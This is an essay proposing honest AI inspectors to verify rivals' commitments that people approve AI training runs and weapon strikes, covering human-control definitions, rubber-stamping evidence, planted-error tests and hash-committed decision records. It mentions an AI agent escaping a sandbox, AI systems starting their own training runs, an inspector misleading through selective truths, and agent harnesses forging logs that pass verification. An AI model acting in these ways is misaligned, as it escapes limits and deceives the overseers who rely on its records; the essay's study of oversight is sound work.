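# Honest AI systems as inspectors of rivals' commitments to keep humans in control

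## Promises to keep humans in control, and why rivals cannot take them on trust

A human-control commitment is a promise by a company or state that people, not AI systems, will make certain named kinds of decisions, or will at least approve them with real power to refuse. The decision might be to fire on a target or to start training a new AI model. Such a promise often serves to reassure a rival, who may make the same promise in return.

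Rivals have trouble believing each other's promises to keep humans in control, because outsiders can see little evidence of whether a person was involved. A strike looks the same on the ground whether an officer or a program ordered it, and a new AI model works the same whether a committee approved its training or an earlier model started it on its own. A rival that doubts the promise has a reason to stop keeping its own. One proposed remedy is to have an honest AI system inspect the logs, deployed systems and internal records of the party that made the promise. It would give the rival only a verdict, in a form agreed beforehand.

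### Competitive delegation

Human control is hard to maintain mainly because people are slow. Suppose an AI laboratory runs its experiments one after another, and each takes two hours plus an average wait of ten hours for human approval. The laboratory finishes two experiments a day, but would finish twelve without the wait. Its managers may think approval is worth the delay, since a person might catch a fault that one model is about to pass on to the next, but they may still drop it if they hear that a competitor has. This is competitive delegation, which means handing decisions to AI systems because rivals do so, or because one believes that they do.

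A small example shows how far beliefs alone can drive rivals to automate. Two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to keep people in charge or to automate. Both think automation is dangerous, but each fears being slower than the other if it alone keeps people in charge. The scores below are invented, with A's score first in each cell.

| | B keeps people in charge | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in charge** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
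| **A automates** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A is sure what B will do, A does best by doing the same. Keeping people in charge earns A 3 rather than 2 if B does so too, and automating earns A 1 rather than 0 if B automates. If A is unsure, its best choice depends on the probability p that it assigns to B keeping people in charge. Keeping people in charge then earns A 3p on average, and automating earns 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so A keeps people in charge only if p is above one half. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or assurance game.

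The more A stands to lose by being the only side to keep people in charge, the surer it must be that B will do the same. If that outcome scores −4 instead of 0, as it might where the slower side loses a war, A needs p, the probability that B keeps people in charge, to be above five sixths. Two rivals who both want restraint, but each think the other only about 80 per cent likely to show it, would then both automate. A's confidence also depends on what B thinks of A, because a nervous B automates too. Inspecting only one side may leave that side as nervous about its rival as before.

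B gains from A's restraint whatever B intends. Even if B plans to automate, it scores 2 if A keeps people in charge and 1 if A does not. B would therefore give the same assurance whether or not it planned to automate, so A learns nothing by asking. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about games with this structure in 1990.

All of this assumes that each rival prefers joint restraint to a lead of its own. If automating alone scored 4 instead of 2, A would do better to automate no matter what B did. This would be a prisoner's dilemma, and A would learn from B's restraint only that it could gain a lead by automating. An inspector could still help, but only if cheating carried a penalty, for instance if B would drop its own restraint on learning that A had cheated. It is uncertain which game real rivals are playing, and it probably varies with the kind of decision.

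### A company case and a state case

In the company case, two AI developers promise each other that no AI system will start a training run, or change its own successor, without the approval of a named person. A training run is the long computation that produces a model from data. Changing a successor means altering the code, data or settings used to make the next model. The promise is meant to guard against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. According to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that this was already happening across the industry, including at Anthropic.

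In the state case, two governments promise that a human will order every attack, whether with drones, missiles, guns or nuclear weapons. The temptation to automate is the same as in a laboratory, but here a delay of seconds may matter, and the person whose order is needed may be killed before giving it.

### What rivals have promised so far

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point, so the American account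 is not the only evidence of the statement.

The commitment is still weak, because it affirms a need rather than promising conduct. It does not define human control, and it covers only the final decision, not the warnings and analysis on which a president would base it. The readout provides no way to check for human control at either stage. The closest it comes is a commitment to keep communication channels open, which would let one government question the other but leave it to take the answer on trust. Dawn added that official talks between the two countries on nuclear arms had stalled, which left no obvious place to negotiate anything firmer. There has since been some progress on AI more generally. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, credits the White House with steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, though a hotline carries only the incidents that a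 government chooses to report.

States have made less progress on weapons in general. They discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its 128 states parties met in Geneva in November 2026 but could not agree on a specific mandate even to negotiate a legally binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Without a binding promise, an inspector has nothing to check yet, although the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann have proposed records that a state could later use to show that a person had ordered an attack.

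The most prominent proposal from AI developers came on 30 November 2026, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as the reason both for building AI and for limiting it. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and would set the first threshold by whether people can still monitor what the models do. They do not say what level that threshold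 would be, who would check that laboratories respect it, or what would happen to a laboratory that did not.

The proposal also differs from the promise in the company case because it limits what a model can do. A developer could stay under every threshold while its models started all of their own training runs. The proposal is more useful as evidence about motives. Altman and Brockman argue for shared rules because cautious laboratories would otherwise fall behind, which is the logic of competitive delegation applied to caution in general. They cite OpenAI's own pause in September, when it stopped training and testing its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a sealed test environment. They write that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI has an interest in making that loss sound large, since it is asking its competitors to accept limits. But it did pause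 with no assurance that anyone else would, so the pressure to keep up, though real, can evidently be resisted.

Anthropic has made a narrower pledge on its own that comes closer to the company case. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei has said that the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the period is far too short to matter. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. A rival faces a further difficulty, because the pledge governs when a model may join the research but not who approves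 what it does there. Anthropic could let the model make those decisions from the fifteenth day without breaking the pledge.

Anthropic has at least begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access much like an employee's, who could in principle see whether a new model had been put to work early. Amodei wants legislation to require such evaluators, along with audits and limits on the speed of self-improvement. He notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed in late September 2026, advocates similar steps. The accord is voluntary, though *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. These checks may not be independent, since *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums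 up the terms as an instruction to the companies to police themselves.

Amodei has a more hopeful account of competition, which he calls the Race to the Top. A company adopts a responsible practice, recruits choose that company because of it, and other employers copy the practice to avoid losing the next recruits. He says he has watched this happen many times. But it works only if outsiders can see the practice. They can easily notice a published risk report, which other companies can then imitate, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the person who approves training runs has any real say. A company that only pretended to give that person a say would attract the same recruits, at least until its staff began to talk.

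Published reports do not give rivals enough reason to trust these promises. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but in the September essay that Ball discusses, Amodei, the company's chief executive, publicly concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A competitor deciding whether to keep its own people in charge is unlikely to assume that the reports are more complete than he admits.

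### The inspector and its honesty

An inspection of this kind has three roles. The inspected party is the company or state whose conduct is in question. The relying party is the rival that uses the result to decide whether to keep its own people in charge. The inspector has access to the inspected party's records that the relying party cannot see. Where the promise is mutual, as in both running cases, there are two inspections, and each rival is the inspected party in one and the relying party in the other.

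Since the relying party never sees the records, it needs some reason to believe the inspector. The proposal's answer is that the inspector is an honest AI system. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define honesty by the relation between what a system states and what it believes, and they separate it from two neighbouring properties:

- A system is honest if, for every statement S, it states S only if it believes S.
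- It is undeluded if it believes S only if S is true.
- It is truthful if it states S only if S is true.

An honest system is truthful if, and only if, it is not deluded. An honest inspector shown well-forged approvals, for example, may sincerely but wrongly report that the inspected party has kept its promise.

The definition assumes that a machine has beliefs. Evans and colleagues take no firm position on how to identify them, but they expect a good method to pick out beliefs that predict the system's behaviour where it is competent and that correspond to the computations behind that behaviour. Partly because this question is unsettled, they prefer to hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness, which an assessor can apply by checking a system's statements against the facts, without considering its beliefs. They also point out that a developer, or the training process itself, could lead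 a system to believe falsehoods that are useful to state, which it could then state honestly.

Their preference is sensible for a chatbot that answers questions about medicine or law, but it fits an inspector badly, at least during an inspection. To judge whether the verdict was true, the relying party would have to look at the records, and if it could do that, it would not need an inspector. So it has to rely on the system's honesty, together with whatever evidence it has that the system is competent and hard to fool.

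Honesty in this bare sense is also too weak for the job. An inspector asked whether a developer had kept its promise could reply that every approval on file is signed, while believing that half of the training runs were never recorded in the file. It would have misled without stating anything it did not believe. Evans and colleagues treat avoiding misleading truths as part of "broad truthfulness", which they find too vague to enforce as a general rule. An inspector still needs this part of it, so for this purpose an honest AI system is one that neither asserts what it believes to be false nor tries to mislead. It must also be required to answer, because a system that states nothing perfectly satisfies the definitions of honesty and truthfulness. The agreed list of verdicts therefore needs an entry for "could not determine", so that the relying party can tell whether the inspector is unsure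 or has not answered.

The idea of giving such work to a machine goes back at least to the same paper. Evans and colleagues listed, among the economic benefits of truthful AI, systems that act as trusted third parties to broker deals between people and systems that detect and prevent fraud. This was speculation in 2021, since the language model GPT-3 was by their own account much worse than a thoughtful person at telling the truth. The research organisation Forethought has since described an AI auditor that would do a version of this work. Checking a rival's promise to keep humans in control is harder than brokering an ordinary sale, because the inspected party keeps the records and may be trying to deceive the inspector.

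## What counts as human control, and how to test for it

An inspector can check a promise of human control only if both rivals mean the same thing by it. The usual vocabulary describes where a person stands relative to a "loop", the cycle in which an AI system takes in information, proposes an action and carries it out. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, a policy paper on military targeting, give definitions close to the standard ones:

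- A person is in the loop if the system cannot act until that person approves or selects the action.
- A person is on the loop if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can step in to stop it.
- A person is out of the loop if nobody authorises the action when the system takes it.

They also describe a person "over" the loop, who sets the task or gives feedback afterwards, and one "along" it, whom the system calls on only for errors and unusual cases. They add a category of their own, "beyond the loop", for systems whose actions nobody can reconstruct later. They want treaties to deal with such systems first, because no inspector could establish whether the owners had complied.

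These labels are too coarse for an inspector. Two people who approve training runs at an AI laboratory are both in the loop, even if one spends a day with the test results and sometimes says no while the other clicks "approve" without reading anything. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes more finely between trivial monitoring, a single human action at the end of the process, and close interaction throughout. But a single action at the end can still be either a considered judgement or a reflex. The labels also do not reliably rank control, since a person on the loop who watches closely and can cut the power has more control than a person in the loop who approves without reading.

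British data protection law gives organisations a reason to exploit this vagueness. Since February 2026, it has entitled people to an explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest the outcome when a machine alone makes a significant decision about them using their personal data. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that these safeguards no longer apply once a human is meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. An organisation can therefore avoid them by adding a reviewer whose involvement counts as meaningful. *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), asks for review that is timely, meaningful and competent, and more than a token gesture. An inspector would still have to decide what observable evidence shows that a review meets those standards.

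### Five conditions

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. Tom Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, summarises what the committee wanted instead: a reviewer informed and independent enough to reach a view that the system's output has not simply shaped. Crick, a British government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer must have permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. Put together, these points give five conditions for real control over a decision:

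- The person has information that does not come only from the AI system's own account.
- The person has time to use it.
- The person is competent to judge it, which includes knowing how the system tends to fail.
- The person has the authority to refuse, and will not suffer for using it.
- A refusal actually stops the action.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. Authority and practical power are especially easy to confuse. For example, a safety director may have the authority under company rules to reject a training run, and may reject it, but then find that the job-scheduling software started it an hour earlier.

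Crick proposes three tests, controllability, authority and contestability, and warns that without all three a human in the loop can hide delegation to the machine. The first two roughly cover the five conditions. Contestability concerns the person affected by the decision, who may need to know that AI played a part and have somewhere to complain. This test is hard to apply to rivals' promises, because the target of a missile cannot appeal and few people outside a laboratory can contest a training run. The closest equivalent is probably a second officer or a safety team with the right to reopen an approval, and an inspector could ask whether anyone has ever used that right.

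All five conditions except perhaps the last are matters of degree, so the rivals have to agree on thresholds. The EU's AI Act shows the problem with omitting them. It requires an overseer with competence, training and authority, but McClune (2026) complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody says exactly how to comply with or enforce this requirement.

### Evidence that people approve without deciding

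A person rubber-stamps a decision when they approve it without assessing it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals to see how well official rules guard against this. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and only seven required human input to be "meaningful". Those seven broadly called for a reviewer who could disagree with the algorithm, understood it and weighed other information, but none gave a standard for telling whether a particular reviewer met these requirements.

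Green then compared these hopes with experiments and field studies. People tend to defer to automated advice, and this tendency, called automation bias, persists after training and even after explicit instructions to verify the system. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust its wrong recommendations more. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, however, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Green still doubts that better training or design can fully solve the problem, because agencies usually adopt an algorithm where it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) likewise describes adding a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses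 as a trap.

Green asks whether human oversight improves decisions, while a rival checking a promise of human control asks whether a person made them at all. A general who considers a strike carefully and makes the wrong decision has still kept the promise. Automation bias matters to both questions, because someone who simply defers to the system hasn't improved the decision or really made it.

The military evidence supports the same conclusion, but less directly. According to Küsters and Conradie, both the United States and Israel formally require a person to approve or veto every target that their AI systems generate. They argue that this arrangement has failed in Gaza and Iran because officers have little reason to slow down when their superiors reward the number of targets and rarely punish mistakes, and because officers may not know how the system picks its targets. Küsters and Conradie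 rely mainly on investigative reporting and legal analysis rather than approval records, so their evidence that the conditions for rubber-stamping existed is stronger than their evidence of how often it happened.

Their main example from Iran is an American strike on a school on the first day of the war, which killed 175 people according to Iranian media. In April 2026 they wrote that it seemed increasingly certain that Anthropic's model Claude, working inside the US military's Maven system, had identified the school as a target. Claude's role remains unsettled. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites US officials who blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November. An inspector with access to the approval records might at least have established who approved the target and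 what information they had.

The best numbers come from ordinary programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, and it used to ask for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let it run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users who saw permission prompts approved 97 per cent of them. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skipped the prompts.

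Anthropic responded by taking the user out of most of these decisions. Since 14 August, an automated classifier has by default checked each action in new sessions on its individual and team plans, and blocked those it flags as dangerous. Anthropic's own staff also use Claude Code this way by default. This shows that a leading laboratory no longer relies on people to approve an agent's actions one at a time. It doesn't break the promise in the company case, which covers only training runs and changes to a successor.

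### Four hard cases

An officer who has a few seconds to approve each strike is in the loop but lacks time, and probably lacks independent information too, because nobody can read much more than the system's recommendation that quickly. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the US Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. ARI argues that a person with less time can become a rubber stamp. An officer who took five seconds over each target could still approve 720 an hour. Five seconds may be enough to notice something obviously wrong on a screen, but not to find out whether a building on an old target list has since become a school.

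Küsters and Conradie suggest a minimum review period before anyone can act on a recommendation. They argue that the delay would have done little harm in the cases they studied, since neither the school strike nor the errors in Gaza involved an emergency that ruled out review. The officer's few seconds might be enough if somebody else had already examined the target properly and the officer only had to confirm that nothing had changed. An inspector should therefore trace the decision back to whoever chose the target. A minimum review period is harder to apply to missile defence, because waiting may mean being hit. The two governments might do better to promise that a person will decide when and where to switch the defence system on, since neither is likely to keep a promise that a person will approve every interception.

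A company board might meet for a whole day to consider a training run but read only summaries written by an AI system. It would have time, authority, power and perhaps competence, but whatever the summaries omitted could not affect its decision. This matters even if the AI system does not intend to mislead anyone. Green cites experiments in which people gave more weight to the factors an algorithm emphasised, without realising it. Language models also present their mistakes in fluent and confident prose, as Küsters and Conradie point out. An outsider who tampered with a model's inputs could lead the board to approve the outsider's plan. The board could guard against these problems without reading everything. It could have a member of staff pull some of the original test results at random, or write down a provisional view before seeing the recommendation, which has improved people's use of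 algorithms in some experiments. A board that takes no such precaution does not control the decision.

The third case is an engineer who lets a coding agent run and interrupts it now and then. Anthropic found that new users interrupted Claude Code in 5 per cent of turns (stretches of work by the agent), and experienced users in about 9 per cent. It takes this as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent, but in a different way. That is plausible, but the reasons for the interruptions make them weak evidence of control. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32 per cent), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). An engineer who interrupts for these reasons may be paying attention to the work without ever having considered whether the agent should be allowed to do it.

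The company promise requires approval before a training run starts, so the test is whether the agent can start one by itself. If every launch needs a separate sign-off, the laboratory will keep its promise even when the engineer is away. An agent with credentials to launch jobs could start a run before even an attentive engineer can step in.

Finally, a head of research might write a policy that lets AI systems launch certain training runs, and then review none of them. Whether this breaks the promise depends on whether "approval" can cover a class of runs, which the rivals should settle in the text. If it can, the inspector has to judge how much the policy leaves to the AI system. A policy that fixes the size, data and purpose of each run leaves it little to decide, while one that allows "any promising experiment" leaves it nearly everything. To check this, the inspector could give several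 competent people the policy and a list of past proposals, and ask which runs they would have launched. If they mostly agree, the person who wrote the policy effectively made the decisions. If they disagree widely, the AI system has been using its own judgement.

### Turning the company promise into questions

In the company case, the promise is that a named person approves every training run and every change to a successor. An inspector could split this promise into five questions.

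| Question | Evidence to examine | A sign of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Did a named person approve each run or change before it began? | Approval times and start times | The run started first, or a program used the person's account |
| Did that person see evidence from outside the proposing AI system? | Documents and test results that the person opened | The person opened only the system's own summary |
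| Did the person have enough time and skill to assess it? | Length of each review, number of reviews that day, training, results of planted-error tests | Forty approvals in ten minutes |
| Could the person refuse without suffering for it? | Past refusals and what followed, pay and targets, interviews | Managers replaced people who refused |
| Would a refusal have stopped the run or change? | Accounts with permission to launch jobs or alter the successor | An agent's account could go ahead without approval |

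The inspector could answer "yes", "no" or "could not determine" to each question. It can answer the first mostly by comparing times, if the records are genuine, which the next section covers. It can test the last directly by having an agent try to launch a small, harmless job that nobody has approved. The fourth is the hardest to answer from files, because staff who expect punishment may never refuse, which would leave no punishment on record.

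The rivals also have to decide how large a change to a successor must be before it needs approval. If correcting a typo in the training code counts, the named person may face thousands of requests and start to click through them, as users of Claude Code apparently did. A broad promise could therefore produce less human control than a narrow one. Anthropic's figures give some support to a narrow promise, because users approved 97 per cent of individual actions but rejected 39 per cent of Claude's plans. They may have paid more attention to plans, or the plans may have contained more to object to.

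### Why refusals are a poor measure

Counting how often the named person refuses would be simpler, but a low refusal rate wouldn't distinguish a careful reviewer of a good AI system from an idle reviewer of any system, since we would expect both to refuse rarely. Green notes that European and British guidance already takes a similar approach, suggesting that a decision counts as solely automated if the human agrees with the algorithm too often.

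Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 proposals and 20 of them are faulty. A careful reviewer refuses 18 of the faulty ones and approves everything else, so the refusal rate is 1.8 per cent. An idle reviewer who knows that the inspector counts refusals refuses 18 proposals at random. The rate is the same, but on average this reviewer catches only 18 × 20/1,000, or 0.36, of the faulty proposals. A high refusal rate doesn't show good judgement either. American judges often override algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, and Green considers most of these overrides harmful.

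An inspector can learn more from the refusal rate if the AI system's error rate is known from another source. Küsters and Conradie cite the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey's statement that only around 90 per cent of the targets identified by Israel's systems were legitimate. If that is right, and if the targets put before officers were no better than the rest, an officer who refused one target in a hundred would have approved at least nine tenths of the illegitimate ones. But an inspector will rarely know the error rate independently, and the inspected party has an interest in understating it.

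### Planted-error tests

An inspector can get around this with a planted-error test, in which it slips recommendations it knows to be faulty into the reviewer's queue and counts how many the reviewer refuses. A careful person should be able to detect each error with the information available, and something must prevent the faulty recommendation from taking effect if the reviewer approves it. The inspector also needs to count how many sound recommendations the reviewer refuses, since a person who refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

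If the reviewer catches each planted error with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of missing all k errors is (1 − p)^k. The table shows this chance for 20 planted errors, along with the chance of catching at least five.

| Chance of catching each error | Chance of missing all 20 | Chance of catching 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a million | 99.4% |
| 13.6% | 5% | 13% |
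| 5% | 36% | 0.3% |

A reviewer who misses all 20 almost certainly catches fewer than half of all errors. But catching one or two proves little, since even the nearly idle reviewer in the bottom row has a 64 per cent chance of catching at least one. A pass mark of five separates the reviewers in the top and bottom rows well, but it does not settle how good a reviewer has to be. The rivals might reasonably want someone who catches far more than half.

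The independence assumption can fail badly. If all 20 errors are of the same type, a reviewer who does not recognise that type will miss every one, and the inspector will learn little more than it would from a single error. The inspector should therefore use errors of different types.

The 13.6 per cent in the middle row comes from an experiment that Anthropic ran before changing Claude Code's default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers refused. The automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

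Anthropic was making the case for its classifier, and the testers were not working on their own projects. An engineer with something to lose would probably do better, but the result is still bad enough to suggest that a human approval step can be close to worthless. A laboratory might argue from this result that handing approvals to a machine makes its work safer, which could well be true for single commands. Doing so would still break a promise that people decide, and a laboratory that thinks the promise unwise should renegotiate it openly with its rival.

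Each tester in the experiment saw only one dangerous command, so the average doesn't show whether everyone catches about one error in seven or one person in seven catches everything. An inspector needs to know about the particular people named in the promise, so it should test each of them many times. Attention also faded during sessions, with testers refusing about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. A test run only on fresh reviewers would therefore overstate how many errors they catch.

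Staff may behave better when they expect tests, so the inspector may measure their best conduct instead of their normal conduct. This does no harm if the tests continue and nobody can tell a planted error from a real recommendation, because a reviewer who wants to pass then has to examine everything carefully, as the rival was promised. Expecting some kind of test also does not seem to be enough by itself to make people careful. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and most of them still approved the dangerous command.

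The reply is weaker if the tests stop, because the result then covers only the period when staff believed they might be tested. It also fails if managers learn which items are planted and warn the reviewer, and it assumes that decisions are frequent. If a laboratory starts only five large training runs a year, 20 false proposals would stand out, so for its biggest decisions the inspector would have to rely more on what the approvers read, asked and wrote.

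A reviewer could also pass the test by using an AI system. McClune recounts a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors who graded answers from OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do it. Someone who approves training runs could likewise paste each proposal into a chatbot and reject whatever it flagged. The chatbot would then be catching the planted errors instead of the reviewer, so the inspector has to check how the reviewer reached each answer as well as the score.

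## Records that can show a human made the decision

An inspector usually arrives after a decision has been made and has to work from the evidence left behind. The most useful evidence is a decision record, which shows what the AI system proposed, what the person saw, who approved the proposal and when. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running AI agents, would also record the approver's authority and any changes they made. If nobody kept such a record, the inspector has to assemble one from other material.

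| Trace | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval log with times | Someone using the approver's account approved before the action, and how quickly | Whether it was really the approver, and whether they thought about it |
| Copy of the approver's screen | What information the person had | Whether they read or understood it |
| Permission settings | Whether an AI system could have acted without approval | What it actually did, and whether the settings changed the next day |
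| Agent transcripts | What the AI system proposed and did | Steps that the software never wrote down |
| Staffing and shift data | Whether enough qualified people were on duty | What they did during the shift |
| Internal messages | Why people approved, and whether managers pressed them | Conversations held elsewhere |

Several of these traces can disprove human control more easily than they can prove it. A roster can show that an officer was on leave, but not that the officer examined a target. If a laboratory logs 200 approvals in a day and a proper review takes 20 minutes, the reviews needed about 67 hours of work, which two people on eight-hour shifts could not have done.

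Timing data suggested that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna were hastily signing off on claim rejections. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents that the doctors had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm flagged the claims and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Without the times, the records would have shown only that a doctor had signed every rejection. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its system let doctors reject claims without examining them.

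Even a log with times may not show what the person approved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The firm's written policy covers only external emails with attachments. Before the agent sends one, a person must approve a permission that names the recipient and the file. The agent, the server that issues permissions, and the gateway that delivers the mail are separate systems, and each keeps its own log. For one email, the three logs match. For another, the agent's log shows that someone clicked "confirm" in a chat window and the gateway delivered the email, but the server never issued a permission. That email broke the policy. The click doesn't replace the permission, because it shows only that something happened in the interface under a user's account.

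In the company case, an approval should likewise name the exact code, data and settings of the training run. Otherwise, a laboratory could use its approval of a small run to start a large one. Zhao also shows that a promise such as "a person approved every run" is easier to refute than to confirm, because one proven exception refutes it, while confirming it requires evidence about every run. If the server's log is lost, the right answer is "could not determine". The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, from December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, but it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

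### Hash commitments

The inspected party usually keeps the records, so the relying party needs protection against later edits. A hash commitment is a short code computed from a record and handed over early, so that the relying party can detect later changes to the record. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) gives the example of SHA-256, a common hash function that turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into 64 characters. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one letter gives a completely different code. Nobody can feasibly recover the text from the code or find another text with the same code.

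As a toy example, suppose a laboratory writes each approval as a number, so that run 41, approved by person 7 at 10:52, becomes 4171052. The laboratory divides this number by 97 and gives the remainder, 52, to its rival the same day as a code for the record. The run had started at 10:00, before anyone approved it, and the laboratory later changes the approval time to 09:52 to hide this. An inspector divides the new number, 4170952, by 97, gets a remainder of 49 instead of 52, and knows that the record has changed.

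This toy code is easy to beat because a time of 09:55 also gives 52. SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible codes, and nobody knows a practical way to find another record with the same code. A rival could still guess a short record. If the laboratory has ten approvers, the rival could compute the code for each approver at each minute of the day, only 14,400 combinations, and see which one matches. The laboratory can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before computing the code, and showing that number only to the inspector.

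A matching code proves that the record has not changed since the handover, but not that it was true when someone wrote it. If the laboratory had entered 09:52 from the start, it would have handed over 49, and the record would still match. Hashing the logs every evening would not have exposed the false entries that workers made at two American power plants. According to a 2016 order by the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, seven people at the Waterford 3 plant deliberately skipped hourly fire patrols and falsified the logs. The Associated Press (2018) reported that at least 13 operators at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had logged equipment checks they had not made.

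An AI agent's log can also pass verification and still be false. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses, the programs that run an agent and write its log. They made one harness, which sealed its logs with a chain of hashes, omit the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. All 28 false logs passed verification. Storing the hashes on a blockchain would not help because, as Brömme (2026) points out in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, a compromised system could suppress the real exchange and seal a harmless substitute.

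A hash commitment shows that a record was written no later than the time the hash was handed over. Rivals can therefore require the hash before a training run begins. A laboratory could still invent an approval, but it would have to do so before the run and could not add one after the run had gone wrong.

### Gubrud and Altmann's scheme for weapons

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, used hash commitments in a scheme for a case close to that of rival states checking each other. They consider it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option. The same drone can attack with or without a human command, and if it already finds, tracks and ranks targets before waiting for a "go" signal, changing one software setting could be enough to remove the wait. States would also consider a full software inspection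 far too intrusive. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that even if states allowed one, the owner could quickly upload a different version afterwards.

They therefore propose to check each attack after the fact:

1. The control station records the video and other data shown to the operator, the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. It also records codes for the operator and the responsible commander, which might be stored in physical keys needed to use the weapon.
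2. A "glass box", a device with openly published hardware and software, stores a hash of the recording from just before the attack, along with the time of the order.
3. The station sends this hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon. That box detects the shot and records when it happened, with a hash of the weapon's own data. The order has to come before the shot, and the arrival of the station's hash shows that the two were in contact.
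4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically check the boxes and copy the hashes. The state keeps the recordings.
5. When the organisation wants to examine an attack, it asks the state for the recording and checks it against the hash.

In the 2013 version, the organisation could ask for a recording only if it had enough evidence to suspect an illegal attack. Altmann would also let it request recordings of randomly chosen attacks, which matters because a well-hidden violation may arouse no suspicion. The request could come months after the attack, when the recording would no longer help an enemy, but probably not much more than a year after.

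Inspectors could suspect that a machine made the decision if a weapon reacted too fast for a person, or if a swarm split into more independent groups than the available operators could plausibly control. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) also suggests examining recovered drones. A drone that could not receive remote commands would be strong evidence of autonomy. This kind of evidence is useful because the state being checked does not control it. But military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data, and drones following programmed routes can look as if they are coordinating themselves.

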